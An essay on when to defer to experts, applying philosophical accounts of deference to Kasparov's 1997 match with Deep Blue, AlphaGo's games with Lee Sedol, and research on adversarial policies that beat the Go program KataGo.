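Suppose two visiting masters have studied the pawn push, and the club player wants to defer to whichever of them understands such positions better. Neither master knows which of them that is, but everyone knows that the better judge will be 90% confident in the push if it is sound and 80% confident that it is a mistake if it is not. The club player starts out 50% confident that the push is sound. If he learns that the better judge is 90% confident in it, he should go to 100%, because the better judge would be that confident only if it were sound. The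 better judge stays at 90% because he doesn't know that he is the better judge.

This happens with every modest expert. Given that the expert holds certain opinions, the person deferring is sure that those are the opinions worth deferring to. The modest expert is not sure of this, so the person can't match all of his probabilities. Dorst and colleagues conclude that if the matching rule fully described deference, nobody could defer to an expert who might be modest.

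A popular repair, called New Reflection, says a person should adopt the opinions the expert would hold if told that he was the expert. In the example, the better judge would then also go to 100%, and the two would agree. But the repair also permits deference to someone who is reliably wrong. Suppose the better judge gave only 20% to whichever verdict was true. If told he was the better judge, he could work out the truth from his own error, and so could the club player. This satisfies the repaired rule, but the club player would be foolish to let the judge bet for him, because the judge would back the wrong verdict every time until someone told him he was the better judge. At even stakes of one unit, the judge would lose one unit on every bet, while the club player could expect to break even by picking a side himself.

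Dorst and colleagues therefore define deference through decisions. A person defers to an expert if, whatever decision he faces, he would rather have it made with the expert's opinions than with his own. They compare this to giving the expert "power of attorney". They then prove that it is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. For every uncertain quantity X and every number t,

your estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, is at least t.

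An estimate of a quantity here means the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. If a club player totally trusts a master and learns that the master expects to score at least 0.7 from the game, the club player should also expect the master to score at least 0.7. He may expect more than 0.7, so total trust can hold even where his estimate doesn't exactly match the master's. Likewise, if he learns that the master's estimate is at most some number t, his own estimate should be at most t.

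The condition has to cover estimates of every quantity, because a person can meet it for all yes-or-no claims and still prefer to decide for himself. In one of their examples, a bet has three possible outcomes. It pays 29 units on the first but loses 3 on the second and 13 on the third. The person gives the outcomes probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%, so he expects to lose about a quarter of a unit. The expert might hold any of three opinions, and each makes the bet worth taking. If the person let the expert choose, he would therefore be committed to a bet he expects to lose, even though he trusts the expert about each separate claim, including claims that depend on other claims.

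A master at the board never announces a probability or an expected score with his move. Total Trust still applies, because it also covers comparisons between two quantities. If a person who totally trusts an expert learns that he estimates X to be at least as high as Y, that person should do the same. So, as in the Deep Blue example, once a master who is trying to score as highly as he can pushes the pawn, the club player should rank the push at least as high as a quiet move, even without knowing how confident the master was or what he had seen.

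Total Trust does not require the expert's stated confidence to be accurate. Another of their examples can be adapted to a coach judging sacrifices. In a quarter of cases he is certain the sacrifice is sound, in another quarter he is certain it is a mistake, and he is right in both. In the remaining half he gives a 60% chance that the sacrifice is sound, but only half of those sacrifices are. A pupil who hears "60%" should therefore believe 50%. Yet when the coach's figure is at least 60%, two sacrifices in three are sound. If he had to bet at even odds on whether each sacrifice was sound, he would win three times in four, while the pupil would win only half the time by guessing. So a pupil who must either let the coach decide or decide without him should let the coach decide. A pupil who can hear the figure first may sometimes do better by correcting it.

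Deference is usually limited to a single question, as in this last example. A pupil may trust his coach about sacrifices but not about money. For deference on every question at once, Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust is equivalent to being willing to let the expert decide. For a single question, they prove that being willing to let the expert decide implies Total Trust, and they conjecture the reverse.

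The club player fails Dorst and colleagues' test for deference on the rook move, as he should. Before the game he might gladly have let the master choose all his moves, but once he has checked that rook to e8 is mate, he would not want the opinion the master had just acted on to decide his reply. Dorst and colleagues also show that if someone totally trusts an expert, their opinions must be an average of the opinions the expert might hold. The master cannot have given the mate more than a tiny probability when he moved, so no average of his possible opinions could reach the club player's 98%.

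Their theory describes what it is to defer and what an expert's opinions must be like to deserve deference. The club player can't tell from the theory alone whether a particular master's opinions are like that, so he also needs evidence about the master.

### Choosing between two experts

Suppose a spectator hears one commentator call the pawn push brilliant and another call it a blunder. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably trust one expert more than another. He defines a novice as someone who either has no opinions in the field or lacks the confidence to use them, so a novice cannot simply side with the expert whose conclusion seems right. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use instead.

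| Goldman's source of evidence | What a weaker player has |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments for their own views and against each other's | None from a silent opponent, but often some from coaches and commentators |
| Agreement from other experts | Usually none until the game is over |
| Other experts' judgements of their competence, including credentials | Titles, often known before the first move |
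| Their interests and biases | Plain in an opponent, harder to see in a commentator |
| Their past record | Ratings and the results of earlier games |

The opponent at the board therefore has the last three, while pupils and spectators may have all five.

Arguments can help a novice in two ways. He may follow one well enough to accept its conclusion on its merits, though Goldman thinks this is difficult because so many steps need expert knowledge. He may also learn from how the debate goes. If one commentator shows an answer on the board to every refutation the other suggests, and the other does not answer his lines, the first probably understands the position better. Goldman gives some weight to quick, fluent replies, but warns that practised debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing more.

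Chess makes it easier to judge an argument on its merits. A commentator who says that a pawn push wins by force can show the moves, and a spectator can recognise the mate at the end but may not be able to tell whether the other side had a better defence along the way.

Agreement between experts is weaker evidence than it seems when they copy each other. Suppose a commentator is four times as likely to call the push sound when it is sound as when it is a mistake. A spectator who thinks the push is 50% likely to be sound should raise that to 80% when this commentator approves of it. If a second, equally reliable commentator independently agrees, the spectator should go up to about 94%. But if the second is only repeating the first, the spectator should stay at 80%. Goldman shows that the same is true for someone who repeats the first opinion only 40% of the time, as long as he is no more likely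 to repeat it when it is true than when it is false. Five commentators reading from the same engine may therefore add nothing to what the engine shows.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because examiners certify people who have mastered what the examiners consider fundamental. A chess title depends mainly on results against strong opponents, so it also reflects past performance and is better evidence than a certificate that rests only on other people's approval.

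Interests can bias people's sincere opinions as well as lead them to lie. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A commentator who once recommended the pawn push in a book has a similar reason to see merit in it. An opponent's interests directly oppose the club player's, which matters most when the opponent talks about the position or sets a trap.

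Goldman thinks past records may be the best of the five. A novice can judge them because a claim that only experts can assess today may become obvious to everyone later. His example is a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Hardly anyone can check it now, but anyone in Santa Fe could check it on the day. People who keep getting such predictions right must know something others don't. Anyone can likewise check chess results, though using them to measure a much stronger player takes some care.

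Goldman calls a claim esoteric if the novice cannot assess it and exoteric if he can, and he notes that the same claim can be either, depending on who is judging it and when. His novice judges the experts because the disputed claims are esoteric to him. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls the alternative, in which the novice tries to settle the issue himself, extremely unpromising. That fairly describes the club player's chances of working out whether the pawn push was sound. But whether rook to e8 is mate is exoteric to him, so he doesn't need to consult the master's rating.

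Most refutations the weaker player thinks he sees lie between these two cases. Suppose he has to judge one position correctly to confirm a mate in one, but ten to confirm a longer line, because the master has several possible replies. If he is right about each position 98% of the time and his errors are independent, he will get all ten right about 82% of the time. With thirty positions, that falls to about 55%. His own reading should count for less as the line gets longer, and for less still if the line ends in a position he has to evaluate by judgement.

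## What did Kasparov read into Deep Blue's moves in 1997?

Garry Kasparov could read a chess position better than anyone else alive, so he rarely had to take an opponent's move on trust. In May 1997 he lost a six-game match in New York to IBM's computer Deep Blue, 3½ to 2½. Two of the computer's moves puzzled people for years, and Kasparov resigned the second game in a position that most analysts think he could have drawn. Some of the evidence about what he was thinking comes from accounts written within days or weeks of the match. The rest comes from books and interviews fifteen or twenty years later, when the story had become famous.

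### An opponent without a record

Kasparov was not clearly the weaker player. He had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997), written by two computer scientists soon after the rematch, reports that his rating was a record 2820 and that most experts expected him to score at least four points out of six. By the rating formula, four out of six corresponds to a lead of 120 points, so the experts were in effect rating the machine at 2700 or less.

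According to Schaeffer and Plaat, outsiders knew only that IBM had remade its chess chip and had hired a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, to work on the program's chess knowledge. A smaller version called Deep Blue Junior had toured the country playing exhibition games while the team prepared the full machine in secret. Murray Campbell, one of its builders, said in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* (2017) that the team had roughly doubled the machine's speed and added many more patterns that the chips could recognise and value. Even Campbell thought a drawn match was the most likely result.

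Kasparov's 1996 wins were therefore against a different player, and he could not look up a rating for the new one. He prepared for the kind of computer he knew. In a Time article two weeks after the match, which Schaeffer and Plaat quote, he wrote that he had relied on "conventional wisdom" about beating machines. That meant avoiding early confrontations, playing slowly, and waiting for the computer to make positional mistakes.

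### The rook move in game 1

Kasparov played White on 3 May and won. By move 44 he had two pawns side by side, each two squares from becoming a queen. Deep Blue moved its rook to d1, which did nothing to slow the pawns. Kasparov pushed one of them, and IBM's team resigned.

Campbell later explained the rook move to Stephanie Foo in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, a 2014 radio story. Deep Blue had been calculating a move that would have made the game last as long as possible, but at the last second it switched to a different one. "Due to a bug in the program, unfortunately, it had played a random move," he said.

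Another of the builders, Feng-hsiung Hsu, had already described the bug in his 2002 book *Behind Deep Blue*. The program had chosen to move the rook to f5, but a fault in its time management made it play the other move instead. The same fault had earlier made Deep Blue Junior throw away a pawn in a training match. A colleague fixed the bug that night.

If the position was already lost, as Campbell says, the rook move was not strictly a mistake and only shortened the game. But programs normally put off defeat for as long as they can, so anyone who assumed that Deep Blue was working properly had to look for a reason for the move. The obvious explanation was that Deep Blue had calculated the longer defence to the end and found that it also lost, which would have taken an extraordinarily deep search.

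Two second-hand accounts, both from long after the match, describe how Kasparov's side interpreted Deep Blue's move. Campbell told Foo he had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night trying to find the logic in it. In a radio essay, Andy Boyd of the University of Houston says Kasparov concluded that the machine was playing at a level he could not begin to comprehend.

Even an expert could easily reach this conclusion. In the online discussion *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, the computer chess programmer Robert Hyatt at first called the story of a random move nonsense. According to another participant, he had also suggested that the rook move might have been the best one Deep Blue could find, which would again imply a very deep search. Hyatt had proofread Hsu's manuscript years before but had forgotten the passage about the bug. He accepted that there had been a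 bug after somebody quoted the passage to him.

### The bishop move in game 2

Deep Blue had White the next day. Kasparov chose a slow opening with locked pawns because computers had a reputation for playing such positions badly. By move 36 his pieces were cramped, and Deep Blue seemed to have a simple way to win a pawn by moving its queen to b6, deep in his position.

Instead Deep Blue exchanged a pair of pawns and then, on move 37, put its bishop on e4, in front of one of Kasparov's central pawns. The move captured nothing and threatened little, but it left Kasparov without active play. He lost eight moves later. He said afterwards that only the best players in the world could have found the bishop move, and in Time he credited the machine with "a very human sense of danger".

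Programmers explained the bishop move as the result of ordinary search. Schaeffer and Plaat report that Deep Blue first preferred the queen move, which won material. When it searched further ahead, it found that Kasparov would get a lot in return, and its estimate of the move dropped. Programmers call this failing low, and it prompts a program to look for another move. The bishop move kept the gains and gave Kasparov nothing in return, and Deep Blue could search deeply enough to find all of this.

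Hyatt later printed what he presented as Deep Blue's log for that move. At search depth 10, it valued the queen move at 55, apparently in hundredths of a pawn. At depth 11, the queen move fell to 32 and Deep Blue switched to the bishop move, which it valued at 37. On those numbers, the "sense of danger" was a preference of a twentieth of a pawn. Hyatt gave the same position to the program Crafty on old hardware, and it made the same switch within half a minute.

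Accounts differ on how long the move took. Schaeffer and Plaat, who watched the games in New York, say that Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on it instead of the usual three. The log that Hyatt printed ends after 199 seconds. The programmers' explanation does not depend on the timing, because the estimate for the queen move drops sharply in the log too. But a 15-minute pause would have looked far more suspicious to someone who already wondered whether people were helping the machine.

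Kasparov seems to have misjudged the queen move. Hyatt says Kasparov believed it won a pawn, and that this was wrong. In *Deep Blue*, another online discussion, between Corbit and other computer chess enthusiasts, a participant reported that the engine Stockfish 14.1 put White 2.28 pawns ahead after the bishop move and only 0.64 ahead after the queen move. So the bishop move, which looked to Kasparov like a refusal to take material, was the stronger move by ordinary calculation.

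In game 1, Kasparov's team had reportedly found a deep reason for a move that had none. Here the move was good and there was a reason for it, but Kasparov got the reason wrong.

### Resigning too soon

Kasparov resigned after Deep Blue attacked his queen with its rook on move 45. Exchanging queens would have given White a far-advanced pawn and an easy win.

Kasparov had another move, queen to e3, close to White's king. White could then take a bishop for nothing, but Black would move his rook to e8 and threaten to take White's bishop in return with his queen. If that bishop moved away, the queen could check the king from one square after another, which is called perpetual check. A player in check must respond at once, so White would never have time to use the extra piece. The king would have no shelter, so the same positions would recur, and a player can claim a draw when a position occurs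 for the third time.

Within hours, people following the match on the internet found a way Kasparov could have drawn the game he had resigned. Schaeffer and Plaat write that his assistants waited until lunch the next day, after he had drunk a glass of wine, to tell him. He thought for five minutes and agreed that he had missed a draw. He later said he had never before resigned a drawn position.

The draw was hard to confirm. Hartston (1997), in his 7 May newspaper column, *Chess*, reported that C.J. Tan of the IBM team came on stage during game 3 to announce that Deep Blue, after several minutes' calculation, had found that the queen move drew. Hyatt, in the discussion with Corbit, remembers people running every computer they had all night before they could convince everybody. The Spectator (1997) printed a drawing line that continued to move 56, eleven moves after Kasparov resigned.

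Later engine analysis mostly supports a draw in the final position. In 2007 a user of the engine Rybka found a line in which White keeps attacking. In the 2017 discussion *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, MikeGL reported that Stockfish 8 had found an improvement for Black and evaluated the position as level. Another participant, Tsvetkov, insisted that White wins in every line. His copy of Stockfish evaluated one possible endgame as seven pawns better for White, while another person's copy and two other engines evaluated it as exactly equal. According to a participant in the same discussion, Kasparov's 2017 book *Deep Thinking* calls the final position lost.

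A tablebase can't settle whether the final position was a draw, because twenty pieces were still on the board. The evidence favours a draw, but an engine's equal evaluation is an estimate, not a proof. If it was a draw, and if White had a winning move on the previous turn, then Deep Blue won the game even though its last move was a mistake in the strict sense.

### What did he trust when he resigned?

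A player who resigns before checkmate assumes, without seeing it played out, that his position is lost and that his opponent can win it. Kasparov had good reason to believe that Deep Blue could win a won position. He concluded that his own position was lost either from his own calculation, which stopped at the exchange of queens, or from a belief that Deep Blue would not have left him a way out.

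Campbell and Mig Greengard, Kasparov's aide, both favour the second possibility. Campbell told Foo that Kasparov might have found the draw if he had not overestimated Deep Blue and assumed that it could not make such a mistake, though he said he didn't know whether this was true. Greengard said that against a human Kasparov would have tried the move in case his opponent had miscalculated, but that "the computer gets the benefit of the doubt", which would be deference in the full sense. But Greengard had worked for Kasparov for 14 years when he said this, so he had joined him about three years after the match.

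Observers at the time gave a simpler explanation for his resignation. The Independent's *Chess* column said in 1997 that he missed the draw because he was "too demoralised to spot it". Schaeffer and Plaat say that he resigned to avoid dragging out the humiliation, and that apparently neither he nor the machine could see far enough ahead to find the draw. Neither account mentions tiredness, which would be surprising in the second game of a match, and he had the next day off. Playing on would have meant an unpleasant hour, but it could not have lowered his score, because resigning gave him zero.

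Kasparov certainly overlooked the draw, since he needed five minutes to see it even after his assistants had told him it was there. His low spirits probably explain why he did not search harder. He may also have thought "a machine this good would never allow it", but the evidence for this is mainly what others said years later. Some support comes from his own complaint, two days after the game, that he could not understand how a computer capable of the bishop move had missed such an "easy" draw. He evidently expected it not to make that kind of mistake, though he may have formed that expectation only after he learned that he had been wrong to resign.

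### A human hand

Kasparov made that complaint to the audience after game 3, which ended in a draw on 6 May. He said he knew how computers played and could not reconcile the bishop move with the missed draw. He even suggested that human players might have been choosing moves for Deep Blue. Campbell was livid. Kasparov repeated the charge at the press conference after the last game.

Schaeffer and Plaat explained the contrast by how deeply Deep Blue could search. The reason for the bishop move lay within that depth, while the perpetual check lay a few moves beyond it. A human strong enough to find the bishop move would probably have sensed the perpetual check too, so Kasparov was right that no human plays like that. But this also counts against his theory that a grandmaster was secretly helping the machine, because a grandmaster should have noticed the danger to White's king.

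In his Time article, Kasparov took the opposite view of the same game. He now wrote that Deep Blue had foreseen the long-term consequences of its decisions to a degree beyond "our wildest expectations", and that IBM might deserve a Nobel Prize for it. Schaeffer and Plaat read this as admiration, but it may have been partly a barb, because he also complained in the article that he still had not received the complete printouts of the computer's calculations.

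Within a few weeks, Kasparov had treated one surprising move as evidence of both human interference and a revolution in computing. If Campbell's story about game 1 is right, Kasparov's team had also mistaken a random move for deep calculation. He could not choose between these explanations by studying the moves, because one can infer very little from a strong move about what produced it. He would have learned more from a record of the search and a fresh run of the same position.

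| If the move came from | the machine's log should show | other programs, given enough time, should |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | That move on top, with a line of play supporting it | Often find it too |
| A bug | A different move on top when the move was played | Usually prefer something else |
| A human | A different move on top, or signs of editing | Find it only if it is good by calculation |

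A log alone would not distinguish a bug from a human override, because in both cases the move played differs from the one the machine preferred. The quality of the move helps distinguish them, since a random move is usually poor, as the rook move was, while a grandmaster who risked interfering would do so to play a good move.

IBM could have explained the rook move on the first evening, when its team found the bug, but players are not obliged to tell their opponents what went wrong with their own play. The bishop move was different, because Kasparov was now accusing the team of cheating and wanted to check the printouts. His objection to IBM's role in the match had some merit. Schaeffer and Plaat point out that the company was both his opponent and the sponsor, so it was paying every official, though they add that this had not bothered him when he won in 1996.

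In Time magazine, Kasparov asked for a rematch of ten games under an independent organiser. He also asked to see beforehand the logs of ten other games that Deep Blue would play in front of his representative. IBM declined and retired the machine. Campbell says the team had reached its goal and wanted to move on. The logs of the 1997 match did become public. Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* lists a 2003 forum post about the log of game 2, and Silver (2015) used the logs in *Komodo 8* when he reviewed the match with a modern engine.

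A log that the accused party releases years later cannot prove much by itself, because they could have altered it. Tests by outsiders avoid this problem. In 2021 a participant in the discussion with Corbit ran Rebel 8.0, a commercial program from 1996, on an emulated computer for an hour, and it chose the bishop move. An old version of Fritz, made by a company whose experts had helped Kasparov prepare, did not choose that move. Kasparov may have known how Fritz played and assumed that computers in general played the same way.

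These tests show that a machine of the time could have found the move, though they don't rule out human intervention. The accusation rested on the mistaken claim that no machine could have found it. In Corbit's *My observations on Kasparov vs Deep Blue rematch*, Hyatt recalls that his own team faced a similar accusation at the 1986 computer championship, when Hans Berliner said they had cheated because "no program would play this move".

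Kasparov later wrote in *Deep Thinking* that he had been wrong about what "really destroyed my composure" and owed the Deep Blue team an apology. He also said that within five years of the match, ordinary commercial programs could reproduce all of Deep Blue's best moves.

### Too little trust in game 6

The match was tied at 2½ points each before the last game on 11 May. Kasparov, playing Black, pushed a pawn to h6 on his seventh move, a known error that lets White give up a knight for a pawn and a crushing attack. Deep Blue made the sacrifice at once, and Kasparov resigned after White's nineteenth move.

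Most observers thought Kasparov had mixed up the order of his moves. The Independent said he had forgotten to move his bishop first, and Schaeffer and Plaat drew the same conclusion from the horror on his face. But more than twenty years later, in an account quoted by the Chess Programming Wiki, Kasparov said he knew the pawn move invited a strong sacrifice. He believed a machine would not give up a piece without seeing a concrete gain, so he expected the knight to retreat. When it captured immediately, he realised the move was in the machine's opening library, the store of prepared moves it could play without calculating.

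If that account is true, Kasparov lost game 6 because he relied too much on his general idea of how computers play and underestimated Deep Blue. He had perhaps made the opposite mistake a week earlier. This is also the explanation that makes him look less careless, so it needs more support than his own memory. Whether or not it is true, he could not tell from the board whether a move had been prepared or calculated. Even if he had correctly predicted how far ahead Deep Blue could calculate, he would not have known what its team had stored in advance.

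### Did the bug decide the match?

The statistician Nate Silver made the rook move famous in *The Signal and the Noise*, his 2012 book about prediction. Silver argues that the move shook Kasparov's confidence because Kasparov took "the counterintuitive play" for "a sign of superior intelligence" and never considered a bug. Boyd attributes those words to Silver, while the journalist Klint Finley has Campbell saying them to Silver. A later retelling in TIME confuses the two games and suggests that the bug produced the move that made Kasparov suspect cheating, but that was the bishop move, which was not caused by a bug.

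For Foo's programme, Greengard asked Kasparov about the theory and reported that he called it "ridiculous" and said the rook move had no effect on his later play. Kasparov had an obvious interest in saying so, and people are often poor judges of what influenced them. But what he wrote in 1997 supports his answer. In Time he called game 2 the decisive game and said it had left a scar in his memory, and his 2017 apology is also about the moves in game 2. Schaeffer and Plaat saw him come down to the auditorium exuberant after game 1, when nearly everyone expected him to win the match easily.

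Kasparov's play on 4 May is better evidence of what he made of the rook move than anybody's memory. He went ahead with the slow, closed game he had planned for an ordinary computer, which suggests the move had not convinced him overnight that Deep Blue could see to the end of long endgames. According to Greengard, he also set the kind of trap that computers had always fallen into, and he was shaken when Deep Blue did not. He may have had no time to prepare anything else, and a doubt from the first evening could still have returned when he was losing the next day. But the bug can have played only a small part in his losing the match. He also played a passive opening, overlooked a draw and, on 11 May, made a pawn move that was already known from opening books to be bad.

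## Can a player stronger than everyone still blunder?

Deep Blue's random rook move came from a bug, which its team fixed that night. But a program whose code works as intended can also blunder, even if no human could beat it over a long series of games. Two cases from Go show how this happens.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

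In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, four games to one in Seoul. By the rating formula, that score corresponds to a lead of about 240 points, though five games are too few to measure a lead well.

AlphaGo searched ahead using two neural networks. Its policy network gave each legal move a probability of being played, which directed the search towards likely moves. Its value network estimated the chance of winning from a given position.

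### Move 37

AlphaGo played Black in game 2. On move 37 it placed a stone on the fifth line from the right-hand edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones on the fourth. This move, called a shoulder hit, presses the opponent towards the edge. Conventional wisdom held that pressing from the fifth line gives the opponent too much territory along the edge.

On the English broadcast, one commentator called the move very surprising and the other said he had thought it was a mistake. In *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, Go forum member Shenoute passed on a report that a move, apparently this one, had made several Chinese professionals laugh. Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 the year before, found the move odd at first and then beautiful.

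Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. That figure measures only how unusual the move was, not how good it was, since a human professional would be just as unlikely to give up ten points for nothing.

AlphaGo won the game, but a win does not prove that any one move was sound. On the day of the game, *AlphaGo Don't Care*, by the Go programmer Kierulf (2016), gave a better reason to respect the move. AlphaGo had broken with professional habit on moves 13 and 15, by leaving the bottom of the board early and then making an exchange that players usually save for later. Moves 29 and 37 made those earlier choices work, and AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory in the area.

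AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a later program that Cerioli and colleagues used to grade professionals, would also have played the shoulder hit, after one other exchange. This is good evidence for the move but not proof, because KataGo learned Go in much the same way as AlphaGo and could misjudge the move in the same way. Human players have also changed their minds. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) credits move 37 with opening up new strategies for people who play and study Go.

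Spectators had other reasons to distrust their own judgement after game 2. The American Go E-Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said AlphaGo had been confident of winning from about halfway, while the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. AlphaGo had also made moves that seemed to give up points. Irpan (2016) traced these to its goal of winning by any margin. The engines that Cerioli and colleagues studied had the same goal.

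### Move 78 and the reply

In game 4 Lee had White, and AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game. On move 78 Lee wedged a stone between two black ones in the centre. Google put the chance of this move being played at 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) reports that commentators thought move 78 brilliant and that AlphaGo's reply, move 79, was a mistake. Lee won after 180 moves.

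9to5Google's *Lee Sedol scores his first win against Google DeepMind’s AlphaGo* quotes a tweet in which DeepMind's Hassabis wrote that AlphaGo "got confused on move 87". He later placed the mistake at move 79. *Human outsmarts AI*, which reprints his tweets, reports that the value network's estimate of AlphaGo's chance of winning was about 70% at move 79 and collapsed only at move 87. Hassabis explained that he was referring only to this estimate when he wrote of the program's "realisation". Anyone who relied on it would have believed for eight moves after the mistake that AlphaGo was winning.

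AlphaGo may have been unprepared for move 78 because it gave the move a low probability. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a forum discussion, Uberdude pointed out that AlphaGo would have spent little of its earlier search on such a move. A program of this kind can reuse work from previous turns, but here it had little to reuse and had to answer a difficult move almost from scratch.

Lee's move 78 may not have worked against the best reply. On the day of the game, apetresc (2016), in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, asked whether AlphaGo, playing Black, could have answered one point away from where it did. Lee might then have had nothing better than a ko, a fight over repeated captures, which apetresc expected him to lose. In June 2016, Aja Huang of DeepMind said that a corrected version of AlphaGo answered the move properly and kept Black's advantage.

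If Black really was winning, every move available to Lee lost against correct play, and his was no sounder than the others. It was a good choice because it set AlphaGo a problem that AlphaGo got wrong.

### Why game 2 made game 4 harder to read

After move 78, AlphaGo played several baffling moves. The Verge reported that commentators wondered whether these were mistakes or strange strategies that would eventually work. They had reason to be unsure, because Business Insider's *Humanity's best Go player finally beat Google's DeepMind computer* noted that AlphaGo's odd moves earlier in the match had usually turned out to be unusual rather than wrong.

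The figures used earlier for the master's pawn push, with a mistake rate of 2%, illustrate their problem. With those figures, a move that looks wrong has a 9% chance of being a mistake. If a spectator decides after game 2 that 30% of AlphaGo's sound moves will look wrong to him, instead of 10%, that chance falls to 3%.

That is a reasonable lesson from game 2, but it assumes AlphaGo still makes mistakes at its usual rate. The rate may have been much higher in the fight Lee started. If it was 30%, a move that looked wrong to a spectator who had learned to distrust his surprise still had a 42% chance of being a mistake. Someone who applied the 3% from ordinary positions would have trusted the move far too much.

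Once AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances had collapsed, its strange moves were mostly a sign that it was already losing, like the invasions other engines try in hopeless positions. apetresc wrote that AlphaGo threw away all the remaining possibilities in its position.

In Game 5, by contrast, AlphaGo's play looked wrong but worked. AlphaGo had White, and the commentator Michael Redmond thought its move 48 looked like another mistake. With move 58 it let a group of its own stones die, just when live commentators had found a serious problem for Black. In *Challenge Match*, his commentary for DeepMind, Fan describes checking the program's data and finding that its estimated chance of winning had hardly changed. Because of the dead stones, an attack in the corner that had failed before now worked. By move 68 the estimate had passed 70%, and AlphaGo won.

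Fan's check was helpful but not independent. It relied on the same estimate that had stayed high after a real mistake in game 4, so a steady estimate at move 58 of this game could not rule out another mistake. The rest of the game is better evidence, though even Fan thought AlphaGo might have missed a chance to settle it sooner. The apparent blunder may have hurt Lee more than AlphaGo. Fan suspected that Lee was so pleased with his gains that he played too safely on move 79, which was perhaps the move Lee regretted most in the match.

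### An opponent that loses to amateurs

Lee found move 78 partly by following a strategy. A commentator quoted in the American Go E-Journal said Lee had been trying since game 2 to take territory, let AlphaGo build a large framework of stones, and then jump into it. According to DW, Lee told reporters after game 4 that AlphaGo did worse with Black and responded badly to unexpected moves. But he asked to play Black himself in game 5, which gave AlphaGo its stronger colour, and he lost. He won only one of the five games, so he had not found a reliable way to beat AlphaGo.

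In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found an adversarial policy against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Like AlphaGo, KataGo combines neural networks with search, and it learned by playing millions of games against itself.

The researchers trained an attacker in nearly the same way, except that it played every game against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo instead of imitating it. The attacker could not see inside KataGo's network, but it could query what the network would play in any position and use the results to plan ahead. It started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

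The first attacker exploited the strict scoring rules used for computer Go. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under those rules. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, this attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

The researchers trained a new attacker against the corrected version of KataGo, and it found a weakness in ordinary play. The attacker gets KataGo to surround a small group of the attacker's stones until KataGo's own stones join up in a large ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside and fills the empty points next to it. KataGo fails to detect the danger and plays elsewhere until it can no longer save the ring. The capture swings the score by dozens of points and decides the game.

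KataGo's strength depends on how much it searches before each move, measured in visits (roughly, the positions it examines). Wang and colleagues estimated that it was already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits, yet at that setting it lost 97% of 1,000 games to the attacker. With ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move even on an expensive home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. More search helped, but far less than one would expect from such a strong player.

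In a typical loss, KataGo estimated its own winning chances at above 99% for most of the game. This estimate often collapsed only one move before the attacker captured the ring. AlphaGo's estimate in game 4 had at least fallen with almost a hundred moves left.

The attacker is not a good Go player and loses to human amateurs, who don't let it capture their ring. So amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs. No set of ratings can describe this circle. Based on its 97% score against KataGo, the attacker should be rated about 600 points above it, but based on its losses to amateurs, it belongs below ordinary club players.

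A person can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the paper, studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help on a public server. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program run by somebody else. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since beaten several other top programs in the same way.

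Once a person understood the idea behind the attack, he could use it without special access to KataGo, even against programs he had never examined. The computer attacker did need that access, and without further training it won only 6% of its games against another program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third.

### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions with rings. By May 2023 the original attacker had stopped winning, losing all 50 games against a network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

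In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues studied this repair and tried two others. In one, they trained a defender and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. KataGo's developer had suggested that the usual network learned to judge whether a group was safe from nearby stones, and that this method failed for large rings. The vision transformer program reached professional strength and beat human professionals in two games out of three.

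The table gives the results of new attackers against each repaired program.

| Repair | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on rings, network of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on rings, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, final attacker from the training | 65,536 | 42% |
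| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attackers used rings. The differences between rings look minor to humans, who find them about equally easy to handle, but a program that had learned to handle one shape often failed against the next. The vision transformer's defeat makes it unlikely that the older type of network caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent who tests its rings.

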